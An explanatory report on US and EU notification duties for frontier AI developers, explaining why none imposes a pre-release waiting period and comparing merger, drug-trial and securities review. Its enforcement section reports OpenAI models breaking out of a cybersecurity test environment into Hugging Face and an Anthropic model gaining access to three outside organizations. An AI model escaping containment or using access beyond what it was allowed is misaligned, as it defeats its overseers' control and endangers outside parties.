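# Existing frontier AI notification duties and why none imposes a waiting period

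## What does a waiting period add to a duty to notify?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and only a handful of companies build them. Since 2023 several governments have required those companies to report on their work, first through a US executive order, then through the European Union's AI Act, and later through statutes in California, New York and Illinois. The duties differ considerably in detail, but none requires a developer to delay a release while an authority reads the report and decides whether to object.

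Waiting periods are common elsewhere in US law. A company that wants to buy a large rival, give an experimental drug to its first volunteers or sell new shares to the public must file papers with a federal agency and then wait a fixed number of days, called a waiting period. If the agency does nothing in that time, the company may go ahead. If the law also lets the agency use that time to object on listed grounds, the period is an objection window.

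### From publishing to a licence

Lawmakers who want to know more about a product, or to have more say over it, can choose among four duties of rising weight.

| Duty | What the developer does | Who has to act | What the authority's silence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing | Posts information for anyone to read | Nobody, unless some other law gives grounds to intervene | Nothing |
| Notifying | Sends stated information to an authority | The authority, under some other law, if it wants to intervene | Nothing; the release may already have happened |
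| Notifying and waiting | Sends the information and holds the release for a fixed time | The authority, before the time runs out | The release may go ahead |
| Licence | Applies, and holds the release until an answer comes | The authority, or there is no release | The release may not go ahead |

A duty to notify only gives the authority information. A developer can send its notice and release the model the same day. An official who reads the notice the next day and is alarmed by it has to find some other law to act under, when people are already using the product. A waiting period gives officials time to read the notice before the release. Even without the power to object, they can use that time to ask questions, warn the people most exposed or prepare a lawsuit.

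Under a licence, by contrast, an agency's silence keeps a product off the market. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, for example, prohibits anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval is in effect for it. An understaffed agency therefore lets products through unreviewed under an objection window, but leaves them waiting under a licence.

Merger law shows why a legislature might require a waiting period. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ) police mergers. Before 1976, according to their *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, companies often closed troubling deals before either agency had properly reviewed them. Years of litigation followed, and even when the government could prove a merger unlawful, courts were often unwilling to break up the merged company. Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act so that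 the agencies could review deals before they closed.

The parallel with AI is closest when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), because copies are then on machines the developer does not control. A developer that only sells access through its own servers can still switch the model off, so a waiting period adds less, though switching the model off does not undo what users have already done with it.

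### The parts of an objection window

Anyone drafting an objection window has to settle six matters: what triggers it, what the notice contains, when the clock starts and stops, on what grounds the authority may object, what happens if it stays silent, and how a court reviews the result. Three US regimes have settled them in different ways. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act sets a 30-day wait for mergers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has 30 days to look at an investigational new drug application, or IND, which a company files before testing a drug on people. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has 20 days for a registration statement, the disclosure document behind a public sale of securities. (Makers of new chemicals also file in advance, under the Toxic Substances Control Act, and the EU has a merger standstill of its own.)

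Under the U.S. Code, whether a merger requires a filing depends mostly on the deal's value, though deals in the middle range must also meet a test of the companies' size. The FTC adjusts the thresholds every year, and the minimum was $126.4 million from February 2025. For drugs, the trigger is giving an investigational drug to human subjects, and for securities it is a sale. Companies can usually tell on their own whether they have to file, which is a large part of what makes a trigger workable.

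Congress left the contents of the merger notice to the FTC, and they have proved less settled than the wait itself. The agency introduced a longer form in February 2025. A federal district court threw it out a year later, an appeals court declined to suspend that ruling, and the agencies went back to accepting the old form while the appeal continued. The FTC and DOJ consider the old form, which is nearly 50 years old, insufficient for reviewing modern deals. A 30-day wait is of limited use if the notice gives reviewers little information. Merger filings are also exempt from public-records requests, and AI developers would surely want the same exemption for theirs.

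The waiting period for a merger starts when both agencies have received the completed notice from both companies. It ends 30 days later, or 15 days later for a cash tender offer, in which a buyer offers shareholders cash for their shares. Before it ends, the agency reviewing the deal may send a "second request" for more documents and data. The companies then may not close the deal until 30 days after they have complied, so the length of the wait depends heavily on how fast they hand over the material. Only a federal district court can extend the wait further.

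The 30-day wait for a drug trial starts when FDA receives the application, and federal regulations (eCFR) require FDA to notify the company of that date in writing. Under the U.S. Code, a securities registration statement takes effect on the twentieth day after filing, but an amendment before then restarts the count unless the SEC agreed to it or ordered it. A similar restart rule would constrain AI developers, who may keep adjusting a model until shortly before release. In all three regimes, the agency can also end the wait early.

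On grounds, the regimes differ more than their similar periods suggest:

- **Mergers.** The test is whether the deal may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. The agencies cannot extend the wait on their own view of that test. If they want to stop a closing after the time has run out, they have to ask a court for an injunction.
- **Drug trials.** FDA can stop a trial itself, with an order known as a clinical hold. For a first-stage trial the grounds include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, unqualified investigators, a misleading brochure for those investigators, and too little information to judge the risk.
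- **Securities.** The SEC may refuse to let a statement take effect if it is on its face incomplete or inaccurate in a material respect. These are objections to the paperwork. A terrible investment, honestly described, gets through.

An AI statute would have to choose among these grounds, and the choice matters at least as much as the length of the waiting period. Under a securities-style ground, an authority could send back a safety report that left out tests, but it could not stop a dangerous model if the report was complete and candid. A drug-style ground would let the authority act on the danger itself, but someone would have to decide what counts as an unreasonable risk from a model and defend that decision.

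In all three regimes, a company may proceed if the agency stays silent, but the agency can still act later. The merger statute expressly provides that a failure to act does not bar a later case. The SEC can suspend a registration statement at any time if it finds an untrue statement of a material fact in it, and FDA can halt a trial that is already running. Once FDA has put a trial on hold, that trial needs the agency's permission to proceed. FDA must reply within 30 days after the company has answered all of its concerns, but the company may not start the trial even if the reply is late.

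FDA's holds take effect immediately, and the agency had to defend that when it wrote the rules. One commenter wanted most holds to have no effect until the company had used up every appeal, which would have largely defeated their purpose. FDA answered in 1987 that its procedures had to fit a process that "gives reviewers little time to decide".

Courts become involved at different points. A merger case goes to a judge first because the agency needs an injunction. In a securities case, a court can review the SEC's order after it is issued. Under the U.S. Code, anyone aggrieved by the order has 60 days to petition a court of appeals. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the court suspends it, and the SEC's findings of fact stand if evidence supports them. Under the drug-trial rules, a company appeals within the agency. According to FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, it can ask for reconsideration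 through an ombudsman and a dispute process, and the agency will normally have tried to resolve the problem by discussion before imposing the hold.

### How the windows work in practice

Merger review is the best documented of the three. In fiscal 2025 the agencies could have issued a second request in 1,944 transactions and did so in 41, or 2.1 percent. Over ten years the share has stayed between 1.6 and 3.0 percent. Under the Act, then, nearly all filers just submit a form, pay a fee and wait a month. In fiscal 2025 the two agencies took action against 18 deals, 16 of which had been reported through the notice system.

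I̶t would be a mistake to carry the 2 percent straight over to AI.

The rate of second requests rises with deal size. None of the 61 transactions in the smallest bracket received one, compared with four of the 19 worth more than $10 billion. Notices about frontier models would be few and each would concern something large, so the top bracket may be the better comparison.

The same figures show how much the length of a wait depends on policy. Companies can ask the agencies to end the 30 days early. The agencies agreed to 1,102 of 1,374 requests in fiscal 2016, none of 780 in fiscal 2023, and 265 of 911 in 2025. The statute's 30 days did not change, but a company with a harmless deal would have waited much longer in 2023 than in 2016.

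Clinical hold rates have varied even more. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, reported figures from an FDA official on trial applications for biologics, which include vaccines and gene therapies. FDA put 26 percent of them on hold in fiscal 2021 and 8.4 percent by the third quarter of fiscal 2024. The official credited revised internal practices and earlier conversations with companies. FDA last amended the hold rule in 2009, so the legal grounds did not change while the rate fell by two thirds. Volume does not seem to rule out a 30-day default either. FDA's drug center received 1,960 applications in 2025, according to the agency's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts*.

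Securities registration is the exception, because registration statements rarely take effect automatically after the default 20 days. According to an SEC rule in the Federal Register (2025), a company can include a "delaying amendment" in its filing, which stops the statement from taking effect automatically, and later ask the SEC to declare it effective on a chosen date. This gives the company control over timing, which matters when market prices move daily. Issuers customarily include the amendment, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2025), so nearly all of them wait for the SEC's declaration even though the default rule doesn't require one.

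Government shutdowns tested that custom. With most SEC staff away, a company could remove the delaying amendment and let the 20 days run. A few did so in the 2019 shutdown, but the vast majority postponed their offerings until it ended. Another law firm, Goodwin (2025), noted that companies filed more than 900 registration statements during the 2025 shutdown, and the staff came back to a backlog. AI developers might also wait if they thought that releasing a model without hearing from the regulator would hurt them later. An objection window can therefore become close to a licensing requirement in practice, even if the law doesn't change.

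### Training compute as a trigger

A law aimed only at frontier models needs some way to pick them out. The usual one is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in training the model. A model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from text in small pieces called tokens, each about the length of a short word. For every token, training takes roughly six operations per parameter: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters afterwards. That gives a rule of thumb:

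operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Many models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and for those the sum takes the active parameters alone. With 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens, it comes to

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to its most closely supervised class, while US laws have generally set their threshold at 10^26. The training compute of the model in the example is 2.4 times the EU threshold and about a quarter of the US one. To reach the US threshold with a model of the same size, the developer would have to train it on about 83 trillion tokens.

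Like the dollar value of a merger, compute can be calculated in advance, before training begins. But it measures the effort that goes into training, and as training methods improve, developers get more ability out of the same number of operations. A fixed threshold therefore becomes less accurate at identifying the models it was meant to catch. The rule of thumb also covers only the main training run. Developers use more compute for later rounds of training and for generating training data, and a statute has to settle whether that counts.

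### Which step should wait?

A waiting period could apply at any of several stages, not only at the single moment this report has so far called "release." The developer first trains the model. Staff then use it inside the company, often for months, to write code or help with research. The developer may next release it to selected customers or outside testers, and then to the public, either as a service or as weights that anyone can download.

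Before training there is no model to test, so a notice could describe only the developer's plans for compute, data and security. A wait before internal use would give officials a model to examine. It would also cover harms that can occur without customers, such as theft of the weights or a model misbehaving on the developer's own network. But it would interrupt research, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether a company had complied. A wait before limited release would apply while the model's users are still few and known, but it would delay the outside testing that might reveal the model's faults. By the time of public release the authority has the most evidence, and for downloadable weights this is the last point at which an objection can do much good.

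Drug law requires a 30-day wait before the first human trial and a licence before sale, so the rules become stricter as more people are exposed. An AI statute could work the same way, with only notice at training but a waiting period before release.

Wherever the law places a waiting period, it has to define the step being delayed, and merger law shows how companies can misjudge what counts as that step. In January 2025 the FTC brought a case against three oil companies over a $1.4 billion takeover because the seller had let the buyer's side run significant parts of its daily business before the deal closed. The companies agreed to pay $5.6 million for breaching the waiting period. Much the same issue would arise if a developer gave its model to ten thousand people it called testers on the fifth day of a 30-day wait.

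## What did the 2023 US executive order make developers report?

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", and from anyone with a very large computing cluster (Federal Register, 2023). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, took on this task.

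### What went into a report

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and escaping human control by deception. A model with added safeguards still met the definition.

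Developers had to report their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated intruders. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, and how those weights were protected. They had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and describe what they had done to make the model safer.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication, but had nothing to report on topics they had not tested.

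Owners of large clusters had to report that the clusters existed, where they were and how much computing power each had.

The order also set numerical thresholds, to apply until Commerce wrote its own. BIS proposed its version in September 2024.

| Trigger | Executive order, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
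| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second, links above 100 gigabits per second, all in one data center | More than 10^20 operations per second, links above 300 gigabits per second, no single-site condition |

The cluster figure makes sense next to the figure for general models. A cluster that just reached it would need

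10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days,

to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum. Real training runs well below that maximum. At 40 percent of it, the job would take about 29 days, so the order caught clusters that could train a reportable model in roughly a month.

The cluster reports would have been little help with biological models. The same machines could perform 10^23 operations in 1,000 seconds, and a cluster a hundred times smaller, which nobody had to report, could do it in a little over a day. Officials would have depended on developers to report those models.

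Section 4.2 also required Commerce to propose a rule for cloud companies under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. This rule, too, would only require the companies to report: they would have to identify foreign customers who used their machines to train large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

### Months of warning about training, none about release

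*Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (BIS, 2024) proposed that companies email BIS a notice each quarter, by April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, listing any training run or cluster above the thresholds that they planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions on the order's topics, and could add others about safety or national security. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete filing and seven days to answer follow-up questions, though it could ask for more time to answer those. After reporting an activity, it would have to file for seven more quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new to report.

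If a developer knows in April that it will start a run above 10^26 operations on October 1, it includes the run in its April 15 notice. If BIS sends questions the next day, the answers are due by mid-May, more than four months before training starts. For any run planned well ahead, the first notice would arrive three to six months before the start. A run planned at short notice could start before it was reported. If the developer decided on April 20 to start on June 1, the run would first appear in the July notice, six weeks after it started.

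The proposal did not require a developer to delay its planned start date, however early it gave notice. A company could train a model while BIS's questions were still open, and could release it even if the test results alarmed the people who read them.

The reporting schedule also fitted releases badly, because releasing a model did not trigger a notice. If a developer finished its tests in late April and released the model on May 1, its next regular notice was due on July 15, and its answers to BIS's follow-up questions might not arrive until mid-August. Unless BIS asked sooner, it might not have seen the test results until three months after the public got the model, even though it could have known about the training half a year in advance.

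The number of notices does not explain why there was no waiting period. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, so it would receive at most 60 regular notices a year. The merger agencies receive more filings than that in two weeks. BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours per company if there were 15.

The order left possible rules on release for later. Another section told the Secretary of Homeland Security to study models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of those models.

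### A power to ask questions

Biden could bind private companies only by using a power Congress had already granted, so he could not create a waiting period just by writing one into the order. For the reports required by section 4.2, he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War statute that lets presidents steer industry for the national defense.

The order did not name a section of the Act, but BIS's proposal relied on section 705. That section, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, entitles the President to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The powers it lists are all means of gathering information. The President can require reports and records, inspect books and property, and take sworn testimony. Congress added in 2003 that this authority includes studies of whether US industry can support the national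 defense.

Anyone who willfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The government can also ask a court to enforce the Act or stop a violation of it. But the violation would be the failure to report, not the release of a model, so a judge would have had no obvious ground for stopping a release.

BIS might have come closer to a waiting period by making a report due before release, but it did not try this. If it had required test results 30 days before any release, a developer that released less than 30 days after submitting them would have broken the reporting rule. That would in effect have been a waiting period, and a court would probably have asked whether the 30 days served to collect information or to delay a product.

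BIS's own defense of the rule would have made the attempt awkward. It argued that weapons makers and other defense suppliers would need advanced AI models to stay competitive, so the government had to know who was building the models, how reliable and secure they were, and whether it should "stimulate development" of more. BIS also wanted to prepare defense suppliers for hostile uses of AI. These are good reasons to collect information, but most of them support getting models to the military and its suppliers, not keeping them off the market.

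### Could the Act's stronger powers have supported a delay?

Title I of the Act goes further than section 705. Its priorities power lets the government make a company fill a defense order ahead of its other orders. Its allocations power covers the distribution of materials, services and facilities. BIS listed the available allocation orders in a February 2026 Federal Register notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*. BIS can cap the amount of a material that may go to a particular use, make a company reserve capacity, or direct it to take or refrain from certain actions.

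The word "refrain" might offer a basis for a delay. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memo for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock et al. (2024) described how that could work. The government could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met BIS's licensing requirements, or order companies that didn't to prioritize other work over potentially dangerous models. They called this an "unprecedentedly aggressive" use of Title I and thought it unlikely.

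The conditions in Title I of the Defense Production Act suit chips better than models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Advanced chips might meet these conditions. A finished model probably would not, because copying it costs almost nothing and withholding it from the public would not give the armed forces any more of it. Title I might therefore have slowed a training run by limiting its chips, but it was a poor basis for a pause between training and release.

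Presidents have also used the Act mainly to speed up supply. During the Covid-19 pandemic, officials used the priorities power to get masks and ventilators made faster. The Biden administration never used allocations, and by February 2026 BIS had not issued an allocation order in over a decade, though it was preparing for actions on copper after President Donald Trump declared it scarce and critical. That same month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make the AI developer Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*).

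### Did even the reporting stretch the Act?

Some Republican officials, libertarian commentators and industry lobbyists thought Biden had already gone too far. Mehra (2025) made this case in *Executive Orders on AI*, written for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Section 705 covers information needed for "the enforcement or the administration" of the Act, which she argued is about securing goods for the national defense. She said that AI was not in short supply and that some of the order's stated concerns, such as fraud, bias and lost jobs, had little to do with defense. She suspected that the reports would mostly help officials design future regulation, and argued that courts might want clearer authority from Congress for requirements this costly.

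Critics had argued earlier that the Act concerned production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI memo called both arguments "legally dubious" but conceded that the reporting requirement was unusual. BIS had mostly used section 705 for one-time industry surveys, and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994, whereas the order required reports "on an ongoing basis", with no end date. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush had objected even to collecting industrial data in peacetime.

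The government had the better argument for a single survey, on the wording alone. Section 705 expressly allows studies of industry, and the social harms Mehra quoted do not appear in section 4.2, which refers to national defense and critical infrastructure. An indefinite register of AI training was harder to defend as a study. Mehra accepted that a president could probably require companies to disclose security vulnerabilities if the order dealt with specific foreign threats. Her main objection was to Biden's purpose, and a narrower order might have addressed it.

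Neither side argued that section 705 let the government hold back a product. Biden's order required developers to provide information about their models but not access to them, so compulsory government testing would have gone further. Ball and Frazier considered such testing in *Kicking the Tires* (2026), when the Trump administration was weighing a review system for frontier models. They concluded that forcing a company to hand over a model did not fit neatly into any part of the Act.

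Nobody had sued by July 2024, when the memo came out, and the order did not last long enough after that for a court to settle the question.

### What companies reported, and what is left

Some reporting took place. On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) stated that developers of the most powerful systems had to share vital information, "especially AI safety test results". Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) had already named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as companies that would have to disclose.

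BIS's proposal mentions companies that completed the survey, but doesn't name or count them. Section 705 protects confidential answers unless the President decides that secrecy would harm the national defense. The survey probably gathered more information about plans than about finished models, since BIS still believed in September 2024 that the 10^26 threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use".

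The quarterly system never started because BIS never finalized the proposed rule. Comments on the proposal closed on October 11, 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. It was still only a proposal in mid-November, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a tracker of AI laws. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His own order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, relies on voluntary participation.

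No developer now owes the government a report under section 4.2. But BIS relied on a separate 2012 executive order for its authority to collect information under the Act, so revoking the 2023 order did not by itself stop BIS from sending another survey. As of August 2026, most of the Act's powers were due to lapse on September 30, and a House bill would extend them to 2031. By its own wording, section 705 lasts two years longer than the rest of the Act, although the Code also cross-references the Act's general expiry clause for that section.

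## What must AI developers tell the European Commission, and when?

In Europe the duty to report is set by legislation, so no single official can revoke it. One chapter of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, usually called the AI Act, covers general-purpose models. It applies to any company, called a provider, that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists downloads, cloud services and programming interfaces among the ways of doing so. The Commission, the EU's executive, supervises providers through its AI Office.

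### The 10^25 presumption and the notice

The heaviest duties apply to models "with systemic risk". *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, includes a model in that class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Article presumes that a model has high impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. A model below that threshold can still be included, and the provider of a model above it can argue that it should not be.

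Under Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, the "cumulative" total includes the main training run, later training and the generation of synthetic training data.

The Commission can change the threshold as technology advances by adopting a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Article 97 of the Act, restated in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), gives Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) three months to object, and either can extend this by three months. If neither objects, the change takes effect. This objection period delays the Commission's rule changes but does not delay any developer's model.

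*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay", and at the latest within two weeks after its model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The notice must include the information needed to show that the model qualifies. For a model that qualifies on compute, this is essentially a calculation. The Article does not require test results, and often there would be nothing to test yet.

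With the notice, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Commission guidelines from July 2025 say this argument should concern the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). For instance, a provider might show that a model trained at great expense on a narrow range of material performs well below the leading models. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently supported, it must reject them, and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for that decision.

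If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate a model it learns about another way, including through an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. A provider whose model the Commission has designated on its own initiative can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class and keep it current.

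All of these decisions concern classification. If the Commission rejects a provider's arguments, the provider has more duties, but the rejection does not stop it from releasing the model.

### When the two weeks begin

The 200-billion-parameter model used earlier as an example took 2.4 × 10^25 operations to train on 20 trillion tokens. It would pass the EU threshold after

10^25 ÷ (6 × 2 × 10^11) ≈ 8.3 × 10^12 tokens,

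or about 42 percent of the way through training. If training starts on April 1 and runs at a steady pace for 100 days, the model crosses the line around May 12. Counting from that date, the notice is due by about May 26.

But the provider knew long before May that the model would cross the threshold. If it settled the plan for the run on March 1, the second half of the rule applies and the notice is due by March 15, before training begins. Recital 112 says providers can know this early because they plan their training and allocate compute in advance. If the model goes on sale on October 1, the Commission will have known about it for six and a half months.

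A provider could dispute when a plan counts as knowledge that a model will cross the threshold, since companies change or cancel training runs. If a model planned at 9 × 10^24 operations unexpectedly crosses the threshold in a last round of training, the provider could release it the next day and send the notice 13 days after the release.

Article 52 does not require the provider to delay release while the Commission reads the notice or considers the provider's arguments, and it specifies no consequence if the Commission does not respond. Like the US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, it may give regulators long warning of a training run, but it does not delay release once the run ends.

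### What providers must do after the notice

*Article 53* applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, with some exemptions for open-source models that don't pose systemic risk. Providers must draw up technical documentation, including how they trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and give it to the AI Office "upon request". They must also give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

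Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with state-of-the-art methods, including red-teaming. Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those from development, and protect the models and their infrastructure against cyberattack. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

The Act requires testing but doesn't set a deadline for showing the AI Office the results. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, does. Signing the Code is voluntary. Providers may rely on it to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55, and those that don't sign must show that they comply by other adequate means.

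The Code calls for two main documents. A safety and security framework describes how the company assesses and manages systemic risks across its models. A model report describes a single model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, and gives the company's reasons for going ahead with it.

| What the AI Office receives | When |
|---|---|
| Notice that a model meets the systemic-risk condition (Act) | Within two weeks of the model meeting it, or of the provider knowing that it will |
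| Safety and security framework (Code) | Within five business days of the company confirming it, which must happen within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before release |
| Model report (Code) | By the time of release; the full version may follow up to 15 business days later |
| Serious incident report (Act and Code) | Without undue delay; under the Code, within two to 15 days depending on the harm |
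| Technical documentation (Act) | When the AI Office asks for it |

The two-week gap before release would make a poor waiting period, though it somewhat resembles one. A company that confirms its framework exactly two weeks before release can send it five business days later, which leaves the AI Office about a week. The framework describes company policy, so it may contain little about the model being released. A company also won't usually need a new framework for its next model.

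The model report is the document a reviewer would most want before release, but it is due only at release. A signatory can even delay the full report by 15 business days, about three weeks, if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, the signatory must send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any important changes in the risks. This extension is the only delay the Code permits, and the model is already on sale while it runs.

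Signatories promise not to proceed with a model until they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. This could delay a release, but the developer makes the judgment.

### What the Commission can do about a model

The Commission's powers over providers follow a rough order, from requesting information to taking a model off the market. Article 91 lets it demand the provider's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.

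If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks, *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model after consulting a board of the member states. It can appoint outside experts and demand access through programming interfaces or to source code. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedure, access can extend to the model's weights, the computers that host it and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to turn off logging that would record what the evaluators did.

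Under *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. A request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model doesn't have that condition and only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The AI Office can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make binding any commitments the provider offers there.

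Article 93 speaks of requests, and a provider that ignores one faces a fine. *Article 101* caps fines at 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage becomes the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, so a provider with turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider that, intentionally or negligently:

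- breaks the relevant rules of the Act, which would include sending a notice late
- fails to answer an information request, or answers it misleadingly
- fails to carry out a measure under Article 93
- refuses access for an evaluation.

Before the Commission fines a provider, it shows the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

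### An emergency power to block a model

The procedural regulation also contains the closest thing in EU law to a hold on a frontier model. Article 5(3) lets the Commission order urgent interim measures before it opens a formal case, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". To do so, the Commission must identify a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and make a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act.

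Combined with an early notice, this could work almost like an objection. In the example above, the Commission would hear of the model in March. It could ask questions in the spring and demand access in the summer, then block the October release if it found an apparent breach and an urgent danger. Since Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, releasing a plainly dangerous model without safeguards might itself be the breach.

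But the provider does not have to wait for any of this. If the AI Office is still reading on October 1, the provider can release the model anyway. An order could also face a legal challenge. Articles 92 and 101 authorize the Commission to set out "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines, but neither mentions interim measures, so a provider facing an order might well argue that the Commission has given itself a power that the legislators did not grant it.

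### What changed on August 2, 2026

Providers have owed the duties in Articles 53 and 55 since August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission couldn't enforce these duties until August 2, 2026, when its powers under Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 began, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The procedural regulation entered into force eight days later.

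In July 2026, the EU passed a simplification package, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as certain biometric tools, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the rules for AI models in Articles 51 to 55, the Commission's powers over models, or the fines in Article 101.

Two of its other changes affect frontier developers. The Commission no longer approves codes of practice by a formal implementing act but only assesses whether they are adequate and publishes the result. The package's preamble describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". The AI Office also became the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, with powers to inspect business premises in the EU and impose daily penalties. This gives the office more power over a developer's chatbot or agent, but it does not add a waiting period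 before the underlying model's release.

### Enforcement so far

In July 2026, just before the new powers arrived, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment during a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post.

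The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on August 24. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026), Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, called the earlier supervision "very cooperative" and took the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expected providers to have their documents ready.

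More than 30 providers received requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web that cited a Commission briefing of September 1. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and transparency.

Ten days after that briefing, spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

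The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The office sent them because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Anthropic's case concerned a model that had gained access to three outside organizations.

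Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that legal experts were questioning how far the powers extend when models escape during testing. The Act's text supports both sides. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market. But Article 55 explicitly covers risks from development, and the Commission treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when a company needs the model to provide a service to others.

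The answer would affect other developers as well as these two companies. If using a model internally for essential work counts as placing it on the market, the model report is due when staff start that use, possibly months before the public release.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the AI Office was preparing its first formal cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic, and could open them that month or in January (relayed by Faisal, 2026, in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Both cases would concern what the companies' agents did during the summer.

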